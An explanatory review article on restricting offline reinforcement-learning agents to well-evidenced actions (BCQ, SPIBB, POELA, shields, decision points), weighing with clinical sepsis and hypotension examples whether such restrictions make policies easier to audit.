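# Restricting an AI's actions to well-evidenced choices: does it make the AI easier to understand and audit?

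## What it means to restrict an agent to well-evidenced choices

A support restriction is a rule that bars an AI system from an action unless past records contain enough examples of that action in similar circumstances. Researchers first proposed such rules for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make decisions from a fixed set of records and cannot try actions out. They wanted to improve safety, because programs that learn this way tend to overrate actions on which they have little data. Some researchers have since claimed that the restriction also leaves behaviour simple enough for a person to read through and check. This claim is separate from the one about safety, and much of the evidence on it comes from hospitals.

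### States, actions and old charts

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation at one moment, as far as the program (the "agent") can observe it. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and a reward is a number that scores the result. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, sometimes at random with fixed probabilities. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from taking it and then following a given policy.

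*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) treats sepsis care as a reinforcement learning problem. It uses the charts of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient's state comes from 47 measurements, updated every four hours. The actions are doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), each at five levels, which gives 25 combinations. The reward is zero until the end of the stay, then positive if the patient survives and negative otherwise. The doctors' own habits are the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that produced the records.

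Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which no hospital would allow on patients. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained policy, and would not use a partly trained one. The system therefore has to learn only from existing patient records. It must estimate what would have happened under different treatment, such as how a patient would have done with more fluid. A policy that only copied the doctors would not need such estimates, but it would not improve on their decisions either. The further a policy departs from what the doctors did, the fewer records there are to support its estimates.

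### Why rarely tried actions look good

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term "extrapolation error" for the wrong value estimates that result when the data barely cover an action. They trace it to several causes. The data may not include the action at all, so the estimate must be based on similar cases. The data may include only a few cases of the action, and those may be atypical. Training also gives most weight to common cases, so it can fit rare ones badly even when they are in the data.

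Errors of this kind can go in either direction. The step that makes them lopsided is maximisation. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program revises its estimate for an action towards the target

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, γ a discount on the future, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′. Taking the largest of several noisy estimates favours whichever one errs upwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what follows: the inflated number enters the target for the preceding state, and the error spreads backwards through the estimates. An agent that could still experiment would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct itself. Offline, the correction never comes. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data in a simulated robot task, one of which had collected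 the data by its own actions. The other did far worse in every trial.

The policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned from sepsis patients' charts tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment is associated with many deaths in the charts. The algorithm scored minimal treatment higher, even though the charts contained almost no examples of it in these patients.

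A rarely used treatment can easily look better than it is by luck. Suppose that, of 100 patients with falling blood pressure, 70 received treatment A, 25 received B and 5 received C, and that the true survival rate is 70% under all three. The chance of seeing a survival rate of 80% or better is 53% for the five patients on C, 19% for the 25 on B and about 4% for the 70 on A. Suppose also that, of another 100 patients in stable condition, 98 received A and 2 received B, with a true survival rate of 90% under either treatment. There is an 81% chance that both patients on B survive, giving B an observed survival rate of 100%.

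### A threshold of twenty

Gottesman and colleagues advised researchers to keep to decisions that have enough data to be evaluated. A support restriction turns that advice into a hard rule. An action's support is the amount of data on it in a given state, expressed as a count or as a probability under the behaviour policy. The agent may take an action only if its support reaches a chosen threshold.

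With a threshold of 20, patients with falling blood pressure can receive A or B, and stable patients can receive only A. This cuts the options across the two states from five to three, and the states with a real choice from two to one. Researchers call a state with a real choice a decision point, though they differ on the exact definition. The recommendations also move closer to practice. The most unusual treatment the agent can now recommend is B for falling blood pressure, which a quarter of those patients received. Without the threshold, it could have recommended C for falling blood pressure, which 5% received, or B for stable patients, which 2% received. With a threshold of 80, no treatment for falling blood pressure would pass, so the agent would have to defer, making no recommendation and leaving the choice to the doctors.

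A closeness constraint, which *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a density constraint, caps a statistical distance between the learned policy as a whole and the behaviour policy. It doesn't forbid any particular action. In the ward example, it might let the agent give C to a few patients but stop it from giving B to everyone, even if B was clearly better. The support restriction would forbid C and allow B for all 100 patients.

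Choosing the threshold is a judgement call, and the results can depend heavily on it. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a simulated ward from about 17,000 sepsis records and allowed an action in a state only if doctors had chosen it there more than 20 times. The best possible policy in this model saves 88% of patients, compared with 77% in the records. With the threshold at 5, as in earlier work, the figure rose to 96%. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the extra survivors come from rare actions that happened to turn out well. When they removed allowed actions at random, results varied more in the low-threshold version, which fits that suspicion.

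Counts also depend on how patients are grouped into states, which the threshold does not affect. An action can have plenty of support under one grouping and very little under another. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated this with new random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

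### Measuring simplicity, and what the measure leaves out

The claim that restricted policies are simpler needs a unit. Suppose the states form a finite table and the policy is deterministic, so that it names one eligible action per state. The number of possible policies is the product of the numbers of eligible actions, and to single one out takes at most

Σ log₂ (number of eligible actions in s) bits, summed over all states s.

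A state with one eligible action adds no bits, since there is nothing to choose. In the ward example, the threshold cuts the total from 2.6 bits to 1. If every action is eligible, a table of 750 states and 25 actions, the size of a well-known sepsis policy, needs about 3,483 bits, and a table of 33 states and 4 actions, the size of a later policy for low blood pressure, needs 66. Comparing these two figures reveals little about thresholds, because the difference reflects how coarsely each group of researchers described patients and treatments, and any states the smaller policy leaves out.

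ICU-Sepsis allows a cleaner comparison because the table stays the same and only the threshold differs. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) count 713 states that call for a decision and 25 actions. Of the 17,825 state-action pairs, 2,238 are eligible, or about three actions per state. Describing a policy takes about 3,311 bits without the threshold and at most 1,177 with it, however the eligible actions are distributed across the states, so the restriction alone shortens the description by nearly two thirds.

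The shorter description works only for a reader who already knows which actions are eligible where. Marking the 2,238 eligible pairs among 17,825 takes about 9,700 bits, even with an efficient code that exploits how rare they are. Together, this list and the restricted policy are more than three times as long as the unrestricted policy. A reviewer with access to the records could regenerate the list from a one-line rule ("more than 20 cases"), but would then have to rely on the records and on the grouping of patients behind them. A reviewer who wants only the recommendations still has to read a table with 713 rows.

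Deferral also shortens a policy without making the decisions simpler. An agent that defers for every patient has a policy of zero bits, but the doctors still have to choose among A, B and C, using reasoning that nobody has written down. A short policy that covers a tenth of a ward's decisions may be well worth having, but a reviewer can't learn anything from its length about the other nine tenths.

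### What the restriction can cost

Treatment C might really be the best one. The capability cost of a restriction is the performance lost when it shuts out better actions:

capability cost = average over states of [ max Q(s, a) over all actions − max Q(s, a) over eligible actions ]

Here Q is the true value of an action, not the estimate. Suppose true survival with falling blood pressure is 70% under A, 72% under B and 80% under C, and A is in fact best for stable patients. The restriction then lowers survival by eight percentage points for patients with falling blood pressure and not at all for stable patients, or by four points on average across the 200 patients. When a stay involves several decisions, the gaps add up over the states the restricted policy passes through. Where the agent defers, the comparison is with what the doctors would have done.

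The value an agent loses by being restricted to well-evidenced actions is easy to define but very hard to measure, because there is little data on the actions it is forbidden to take. Restricted agents often outperform unrestricted ones in experiments, but this shows only that the unrestricted agents chose badly among actions they could not judge, and some of those actions may still have been useful.

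The ICU-Sepsis benchmark can hide how much capability an agent loses when it is restricted to well-evidenced choices. For the 15,587 state-action pairs without enough records, it assumes by default that the action works like the average of the state's eligible actions. Alif and colleagues point out that this assumption automatically makes the best restricted policy the best policy overall, so the benchmark reports no loss of capability, whatever the true loss. The software can also assume that every such action kills the patient. A policy that picks treatments at random saves 78% of patients under the first assumption and less than 1% under the second. If rarely used treatments were highly beneficial, the random policy could save 99.7%, compared with 87.5% for the best restricted policy. In this model, the records are therefore compatible with both no loss and a loss of 12 percentage points.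 When Alif and colleagues compared pairs of learned policies in which at least one used poorly supported actions, the records alone were enough to determine the better policy in 6.6% of the comparisons.

### Checking a policy against old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do, using data produced by another policy, called the behaviour policy. Its basic tool is importance weighting, which gives each record a weight equal to the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Records count for more when the new policy is more likely than the behaviour policy to take the recorded action. The estimate is the weighted average of the outcomes. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) explains that dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias but usually makes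 the estimate more stable.

An example with five patients whose blood pressure is falling can show the method's weakness. Three received A, one received B and one received C, and the doctors' probabilities for the three are still 70%, 25% and 5%.

| Treatment received | Doctors' probability | Weight under a policy giving A 20%, B 30%, C 50% | Weight under a policy giving A 40%, B 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
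| A | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
| Effective sample size | | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The bottom row shows the effective number of records behind each estimate, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends this formula as a routine diagnostic. For the policy that uses C, the five records are equivalent to 1.4. Suppose two of the patients on A survived and the patient on B died. The estimated survival rate is then 88% if the patient on C survived and 5% if that patient died. The policy that keeps to eligible treatments has 2.5 effective records, which is better but still too few to trust the estimate.

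Over a whole stay the weights multiply, so few charts still count towards the estimate. If doctors choose their favourite treatment 70% of the time, a policy that always recommends the favourite will match about one chart in a hundred through 13 consecutive decisions. Gottesman and colleagues found similarly few matches among 3,855 test patients. On average, doctors had treated only 25 of them throughout as the learned policy would have. For a policy that always followed the doctors' most common action, the number was 167, and those patients had unusually short stays. Staying near usual practice therefore helped a good deal, but the estimate was still based on only about 4% of the charts.

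More recent work had the same problem with far more patients. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug choices for 44,894 stroke patients and obtained an effective sample size of 0.21%, or roughly 94 people. The learning algorithms' estimates of their own policies' value were 5 to 131 times as high as those from a separate model fitted only for evaluation. Rhee also found a problem that no threshold on counts would catch. The outcome score partly recorded how ill patients had been on arrival. Once Rhee removed that component, an apparently solid improvement over the doctors shrank by three quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A shortage of cases did not explain this, since even the rarest of the six treatments had some 760 patients.

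### Four tests of legibility

Legibility is how well a person can understand and check what an agent does. Four tests make the term more specific, and a policy can pass one and fail another.

Size is the amount a reviewer has to read. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict standard, under which a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculations in reasonable time. Lipton also notes that a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a recommendation, can be quick to follow for one patient but far too big to read in full.

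Traceability is whether a reviewer can get from a recommendation to the recorded cases behind it. A support restriction affects this test most directly, because every eligible action must have a minimum number of recorded cases. Rhee's result shows that those cases can still be misleading.

Checkability concerns the claimed value of the policy: do the records allow anyone to confirm it? Effective sample size is the usual warning light.

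The last test is how often reviewers who are given the policy correctly predict its output or find errors planted in it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured prediction for mathematical formulas, scoring answers to multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output. A report that clinicians found a policy easy to discuss is weaker evidence, because people can be comfortable with a policy and still miss its flaws.

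### Two accounts of where legibility comes from

The claim that restricting an agent to well-evidenced choices makes it easier to understand goes back to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*. They reasoned that records can support a recommendation only where doctors treat similar patients differently. An agent that makes recommendations only in those cases makes few enough for clinicians to inspect every one. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, restated the idea for an agent that changes current practice only where the records contain many relevant examples and otherwise defers. They argue that this produces a few valuable changes that a clinician can easily review.

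Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, offers the best-known alternative account of how to make models understandable. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that a model's legibility comes from its form, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Rudin mainly criticizes the practice of building an opaque model and then fitting a second model to explain it. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin also denies that legible models must perform worse. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

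Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, loosen this a little by defining an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. They warn against equating interpretability with brevity, and accept that very small models nearly always lose some accuracy. They also list interpretable reinforcement learning among ten problems still to solve. A support restriction could count as one of their constraints, but it limits only which actions a policy may output, not how the policy chooses them. For example, Rhee's stroke data describe each patient by 421 features, and a neural network trained on them could choose only eligible treatments without people being able to understand how it chose them.

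The two accounts are compatible, and *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), a study of arthritis and sepsis care, includes both. It credits the model's tree structure with making the policy interpretable, and the limit on the number of actions with keeping the policy close enough to practice for reliable evaluation. On this account, the restriction makes the policy easier to check, while the tree keeps it small. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the restriction itself reduces how much there is to read. When a project adopts both a restriction and a simple model, researchers can't tell which one helped unless they vary one and hold the other fixed.

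## General algorithms that forbid rarely tried actions

Computer scientists developed the first support restrictions using video games, simulated robots and small mazes. Most of their algorithms restrict a neural network and do nothing else to keep the policy simple, which makes them useful for judging how much a restriction adds to legibility without a decision tree or a short list of rules.

### BCQ: a filter on relative frequency

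Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) changes one step of ordinary Q-learning. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced it in the paper that coined "extrapolation error", starting with a version for small tables of states. The target for an action's value becomes

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken only over actions a′ that the data contain in s′

Actions with no records can no longer inflate the estimates, but a single record is enough for an action to be allowed. If an action always has the same effect in the same state, one record is enough to show that effect, and Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in this case the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. In a hospital, the same treatment can affect similar patients differently, so a bad treatment could be allowed because one patient happened to do well on it.

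Larger problems have too many states for a table, so BCQ trains a second model, G, to estimate how likely the behaviour policy is to take each action. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the rule for problems with a fixed menu of actions:

π(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s, a) among those with G(a | s) / max G(â | s) > τ

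The denominator is the probability of the most common action in that state. With τ at 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning, and with τ at 1 it imitates the data. The experiments set τ to 0.3. Of the ward patients with falling blood pressure, 70 received treatment A, 25 received B and 5 received C. The ratios are 1, 0.36 and 0.07, so BCQ would allow A and B, as the threshold of 20 cases did. The two rules can give different results when data are scarce. If the ward had seen only three such patients, two on A and one on B, treatment B would have a ratio of 0.5, and BCQ would allow it on the evidence of one case. BCQ therefore guarantees no minimum amount of evidence. It also always leaves at least one action eligible, so the agent never defers.

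The best-known results for this version are from 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest. A partly trained agent played nine Atari games with some random moves mixed in, producing 10 million recorded steps per game. The restriction prevented the collapse that ordinary Q-learning suffered, and BCQ outperformed every other offline method in all nine games. In most of them, however, it only matched the agent that had produced the data when that agent played without random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues call this closer to robust imitation than to real offline learning.

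BCQ's filter gives a reviewer little help. The Atari policy takes in four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, and one layer of its network alone has about 1.6 million weights. The filter reduces the number of moves allowed at each moment, but there are far too many possible images for anyone to list the allowed moves for each. The filter also depends on G, another neural network, so a reviewer who asks why a move was eligible gets an estimated probability, not a list of cases. The original version for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, has four networks: one proposes actions that resemble the data, one adjusts them and two estimate their value. Researchers have since applied BCQ to patients' records too, but the policy still consists of neural networks.

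### SPIBB: copying the behaviour policy where cases are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use counts instead. Their method, SPIBB, takes the behaviour policy as a baseline and falls back on it wherever the data are thin. It first counts how often each action occurs in each state, N(s, a), and marks every pair whose count is below a threshold N∧. For the marked pairs, the new policy copies the baseline's probability:

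π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) if N(s, a) < N∧

The algorithm gives all the remaining probability in that state to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. It then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats the step until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the estimated survival rates on the ward are 70% for A, 72% for B and 80% for C. The rules then lead to different treatment for patients with falling blood pressure:

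| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| No restriction | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| BCQ, τ = 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SPIBB, threshold of 20 cases | 0% | 95% | 5% |

SPIBB keeps treatment C at the doctors' rate rather than forbidding it. Where no action reaches the threshold, it chooses every treatment as often as the doctors did. This resembles deferring to a doctor, except that the agent draws a treatment at random from the doctors' frequencies, whereas a doctor would look at the patient. A variant lets the agent use a rare action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. If C seemed the worst treatment, the variant would drop it and give everyone B. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes the first version as the one with a safety proof and the variant as an empirical improvement.

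The proof says that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than a margin ζ. It extends an earlier result, which gives a number of cases per state-action pair that is enough for such a guarantee:

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ)

Here V is the largest possible return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Laroche and colleagues' test maze has 25 cells and four moves, with a discount of 0.95 and a largest return of 1. Under the formula, being 95% sure of losing no more than 0.1 requires about 8.2 million examples of every move in every cell. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20. At thresholds that low, the evidence for safety comes almost entirely from the experiments rather than the proof.

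The experiments are also old by now, but they are quite convincing on safety. In the maze, the agent moves in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and trained a policy on each. Unrestricted learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from very large datasets, because the baseline made some moves so rarely that they appeared only once or twice. Even in the worst 1% of runs, the SPIBB variant scored above the baseline on average.

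In randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, SPIBB did worse than unrestricted learning on small datasets, both on average and in the worst runs. This is direct evidence that the restriction can reduce capability, because researchers can run every policy in a simulator and measure its true value.

SPIBB gives a reviewer more useful information than BCQ does when there are few states. At most one action per state gains probability, so in the maze, every departure from the baseline fits in a list of at most 25 lines, each with its count of supporting cases. The list makes sense only to someone who already understands the baseline, which in a hospital is an estimate of what many doctors tend to do. Sharma, Benac and colleagues later compared SPIBB with their own method, which defers outright.

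The advantage fades in larger problems. Laroche and colleagues combined SPIBB with a neural network for a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, and replaced counts with "pseudo-counts". Each recorded use of the same action adds between 0 and 1, depending on how close its state was to the current one. Once the threshold reached 8, SPIBB improved on the baseline even in the worst tenth of runs, while ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline on average. But a pseudo-count of 8 can come from eight nearly identical cases or eighty barely similar ones, and there is no longer a finite list of departures from the baseline to read.

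### POELA: what happened to similar patients

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, give a different reason to restrict actions. Importance weighting ignores any record whose action the new policy would never take, so an algorithm that searches for the policy with the best estimate can choose one that avoids the actions in records with bad outcomes. Suppose five patients arrive mildly ill and survive, and five arrive very ill and die. A policy that copies the doctors for the first group and picks a treatment nobody received for the second matches only the five survivors' charts, so its estimated survival rate is 100%. Holding back some charts for a final check doesn't reliably help, because the estimate can ignore the very ill patients in those charts too.

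The remedy in their algorithm, POELA, is to make an action eligible only if someone took it in a similar state:

A(x) = { a : the data contain a in some state x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ d }

Liu and colleagues argue that a threshold on estimated probability, as in BCQ, is a poor substitute, because a model of the doctors' habits may give a treatment a fair probability for a patient even though no similar patient received it. For one sepsis patient they followed through a stay, the two rules allowed quite different sets of doses, and neither was consistently stricter.

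Liu and colleagues first tested POELA on a simulator of brain tumours under chemotherapy, where the policy decides each month for 30 months whether to give the drug. On a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best policy learned by trial and error scores 100, POELA scored 95.9, a method that used a probability threshold scored 77.0, and BCQ scored 13.6. The estimated score for POELA's policy was off by about one point, while the estimate for BCQ's policy was 80 points too high. The recorded state in this test left out information that affected the outcome. When they added it, BCQ rose to 82.7 and another cautious value-based method reached 99.98, ahead of POELA's 89.5. POELA's large advantage is therefore limited to problems with incomplete records, which most hospitals have.

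The second test used the records of 14,971 sepsis patients, with a fifth held back for the final evaluation. On those 2,995 patients, POELA's estimated score was 92.3, against 81.1 for the clinicians, with an effective sample size of 437. The method with a probability threshold scored 90.2, and its uncertainty interval overlaps POELA's. Liu and colleagues had to estimate the doctors' habits from the records, and the results depended on how they did it. When they used a neural network instead of a comparison with the 100 most similar patients, POELA's score fell to 86.4, and the lower end of its interval, 79.7, was below the clinicians' score. The evidence that POELA would beat doctors is therefore weaker than it appears from the 92.3 score alone. It also depends on the records including everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

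POELA's rule is the most useful of the three for traceability, because a reviewer can ask for the nearby cases behind any eligible dose and read the charts. However, one nearby case is enough to make a dose eligible, and "nearby" means a distance computed over 44 measurements, which may not match a doctor's idea of a similar patient. The policy that chooses among the eligible doses is still a neural network.

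### A dial instead of a rule

Some methods leave every action available. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains value estimates to form a lower bound on the policy's true value. Actions that are rare in the data then tend to receive low estimates, so no explicit rule has to exclude them.

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, hand the decision about caution to the person who operates the system. Their policy takes an extra input, λ, between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm draws λ at random and maximises

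λ · (predicted reward) − (1 − λ) · (squared distance from the original policy's action)

summed over a simulated run. After training, the user can turn λ like a dial. At 0 the system imitates the behaviour it replaces, and at 1 it pursues the predicted reward with no regard for familiarity. Swazinna and colleagues suggest starting at 0, moving up in small steps and going back as soon as performance drops or the behaviour becomes uncomfortable.

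The tests used 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant. At the best setting of λ, the policy matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of them. Raising λ also had predictable effects. Performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell, while the distance from the original behaviour grew steadily. By contrast, policies trained separately with slightly different settings often behaved very differently. On one dataset recorded under mediocre control, a user who followed the cautious procedure would have stopped at λ = 0.2.

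This is a closeness constraint, and it helps an overseer in a different way from a list of eligible actions. The operator starts from known behaviour and can undo each step. The policy is no easier to read, since it is a neural network with about 180 inputs, and the distance measures how far it has moved from familiar behaviour but does not identify the situations where it moved. Someone must also watch the live system and notice a decline in time. This is reasonable in a plant that reports its output every minute, but on a ward where the outcome is survival, a decline would take many patients to detect.

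### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Reviewers may not be able to tell how an agent will behave by reading its reward function instead of examining its network, even though the function is short and defines what the agent was meant to achieve. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards: zero for everything, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Many of the agents behaved well anyway. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, agents with wrong rewards often did better than agents that imitated the data, and occasionally better than those trained on the true reward.

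Li and colleagues trace this to two causes that work together. The first is pessimism, their term for any device that steers an agent away from poorly recorded actions and states, including rules that prune rare actions. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect solves the problem

maximise the given reward, subject to staying within the recorded data over the long run

The second cause is how people collect data. A recording of the hopping robot stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are those where it stayed upright. An agent that tries to remain within the data for as long as possible learns to stay upright, whatever the reward. All three wrong rewards led to the same successful policy in a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid.

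The effect disappears when the data don't favour good behaviour. In a running task where every recording lasts 1,000 steps, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Diverse data also weakened the effect, because there were then many good and bad ways to stay within the records. Results also varied by algorithm, and conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a two-legged walking task. The five algorithms did not include BCQ or SPIBB, so it is unclear how strongly the effect applies to them, although the mechanism should be similar.

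For an audit, the dataset is therefore part of the specification. Two agents with the same reward can behave differently because one team stopped its recordings at the first mistake and the other didn't. Li and colleagues also warn that, conversely, biased data can make an agent learn the wrong behavior despite a correct reward. Hospital records could have either effect, because a short stay may end in a quick recovery or in death. A reviewer needs to know which cases the data include, why records end and how the software treats those endings.

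Li and colleagues suggest retraining the agent on three wrong rewards as a practical check. Their score is the best achievable return divided by the gap between that return and the worst return among the three retrained agents. If the best return is 100 and the worst agent gets 80, the score is 5, and the agent's performance depends mostly on the data rather than the reward. If the worst agent gets 0, the score is 1. The check requires measuring the true return, so it is much easier in a simulator than on a hospital ward.

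The same mechanism gives people some control over an agent's behaviour, because they can delete records from its training data, and a reviewer can inspect that change line by line. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from the records of a set of robot tasks and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The agents did about as well as specialised safe-learning methods and mostly avoided unsafe behaviour, except on one group of tasks where other methods also failed.

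### Shields: common actions can be dangerous too

A count measures how much is known about an action, not how safe it is, so a common action can still be harmful. Where data are scarce, SPIBB also copies the baseline's choices, including bad ones. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore combines SPIBB with a shield, which is a list of the actions that are safe enough in each state. People specify which states are unsafe, which are the goal and which transitions between states are possible. The algorithm uses the data to estimate an interval for the probability of each transition. It permits an action only if the agent can still reach the goal safely with high enough probability under the worst values in those intervals. The accepted risk was 20% in three of the test problems and 1% in the fourth. Shielded SPIBB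 removes the barred actions from the baseline, spreads their probability evenly over the permitted ones and then improves the policy as SPIBB normally does.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. The shielded versions did better with small datasets. With large ones, both versions usually reached similar scores, so the shield did not visibly reduce capability there. The clearest result came from a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states, where the average score of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. Galesloot and colleagues caution that a shield can block an action that offers a high reward at a small risk.

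The formal guarantee is harder to obtain than these results suggest. The half-width of each interval is

√( ln(2/δ_T) / 2N )

where N is the number of cases and δ_T is the permitted chance of error, shared out over all transitions. In the random test problems, which have 50 states, four actions and four possible outcomes for each, it takes about 480 cases of one action in one state to narrow the interval to ten percentage points either way. With three cases, the count threshold in the same experiments, the interval covers every probability from 0 to 1. If no action in a state passes, the algorithm permits the one that comes closest, along with any that are nearly as good, and the guarantee no longer holds there. Much of the benefit on small datasets probably comes from this ranking of the least risky options.

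The list of unsafe states, which people wrote and can debate, is the easiest part of a shield for a reviewer to read. The permitted actions are harder to check because Pacman has about 470,000 state-action pairs and the set of permitted actions depends on the amount of data. As the records grow, the intervals shrink and the shield permits more actions. In some tests, this made the shielded baseline perform worse.

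*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and updates the shield continuously as the agent collects new data. The agent then has to try some actions outside the permitted set to learn about them, so exploration conflicts with safety. Apart from these trials, the shield overrides the agent's choice only when it is outside the permitted set, so a log of the overrides could be short enough to read. But the permitted set keeps changing, so a reviewer who approved it one month would have to review it again the next.

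## Decision points in intensive care: recommending in few places and deferring elsewhere

In intensive care, researchers have used support to decide both which actions an agent may choose and whether it should recommend anything at all. Most of this work deals with hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. Where the records show doctors making different choices for similar patients, the agent recommends one of those choices, and elsewhere it defers to current practice.

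### Finding the places where doctors disagree

The idea began in a Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2020), which used states with several well-recorded actions in two ways. It constrained the actions available to a standard algorithm to make learning safer. It also used another algorithm to simplify a complex problem into a set of regions, so that the results would be easier to understand.

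The 2021 paper joined the two in one procedure. Zhang and colleagues trained on hourly records from 11,739 intensive-care stays and reduced the treatments to four: nothing, fluids, vasopressors, or both. Out of 111 measurements, they kept the 20 that best predicted what doctors did. The procedure scores the similarity of two patient-hours, x and x′, as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖w ⊙ (x − x′)‖²)

The formula multiplies the difference on each measurement by a weight, squares the results, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means identical. The weights w come from training the score to predict doctors' treatments, so a measurement counts for more if doctors respond to it. Two patient-hours are neighbours if they score at least 0.95, which allows a total squared difference of up to about 0.05. A treatment is valid for a patient-hour if at least 20 neighbours received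 it. A patient-hour with two or more valid treatments is a decision point.

As stated, this rule counts hours rather than patients, so one patient who spent a day in a steady condition on the same drug could supply all 20 neighbours.

The procedure then groups the decision points into regions. It starts with one large cluster and splits any cluster in which patients on different treatments differ too much on some measurement, because the treatments would then go to different kinds of patients. It also splits clusters that patients often leave and re-enter within three hours, because the agent could otherwise learn to keep a patient returning to the same cluster without ever reaching an outcome. This produced 33 regions. The agent learns to recommend one valid treatment for each region and ignores every hour outside them.

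Most of the visible simplicity came from the clustering. The support rule by itself left well over 100,000 places to make a recommendation, since the largest region alone contains 117,730 decision points, more than a fifth of the 555,196 patient-hours in the training data. Clustering reduced these places to 33 rows, and ignoring doses kept each row short. Zhang and colleagues did not test how well 33 clusters of all the patient-hours would have worked without the support rule, so we cannot tell whether the rule contributed to the reduction.

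Clustering also weakened the link between recommendations and evidence. The procedure checks the 20-case minimum for each patient-hour before it forms the regions, and the smallest region has only 13 decision points. A clinician reading that region's row would be wrong to assume that at least 20 similar cases in the region support the recommendation.

The restriction did make the policy's claimed value easier to check. Zhang and colleagues trained three policies with different rewards: one based on blood pressure and urine output, one on the death rate for each treatment in each region, and one on survival at the end of the stay. On 3,914 test stays, off-policy evaluation scored the policies −0.93, −0.94 and −0.94 and the doctors −1.11, where higher is better. The effective sample sizes were 1,945, 1,895 and 1,921, against 3,884 for the doctors' own policy, so about half the test data supported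 each estimate. In a test set of similar size, only 25 patients had received treatment that matched Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policy.

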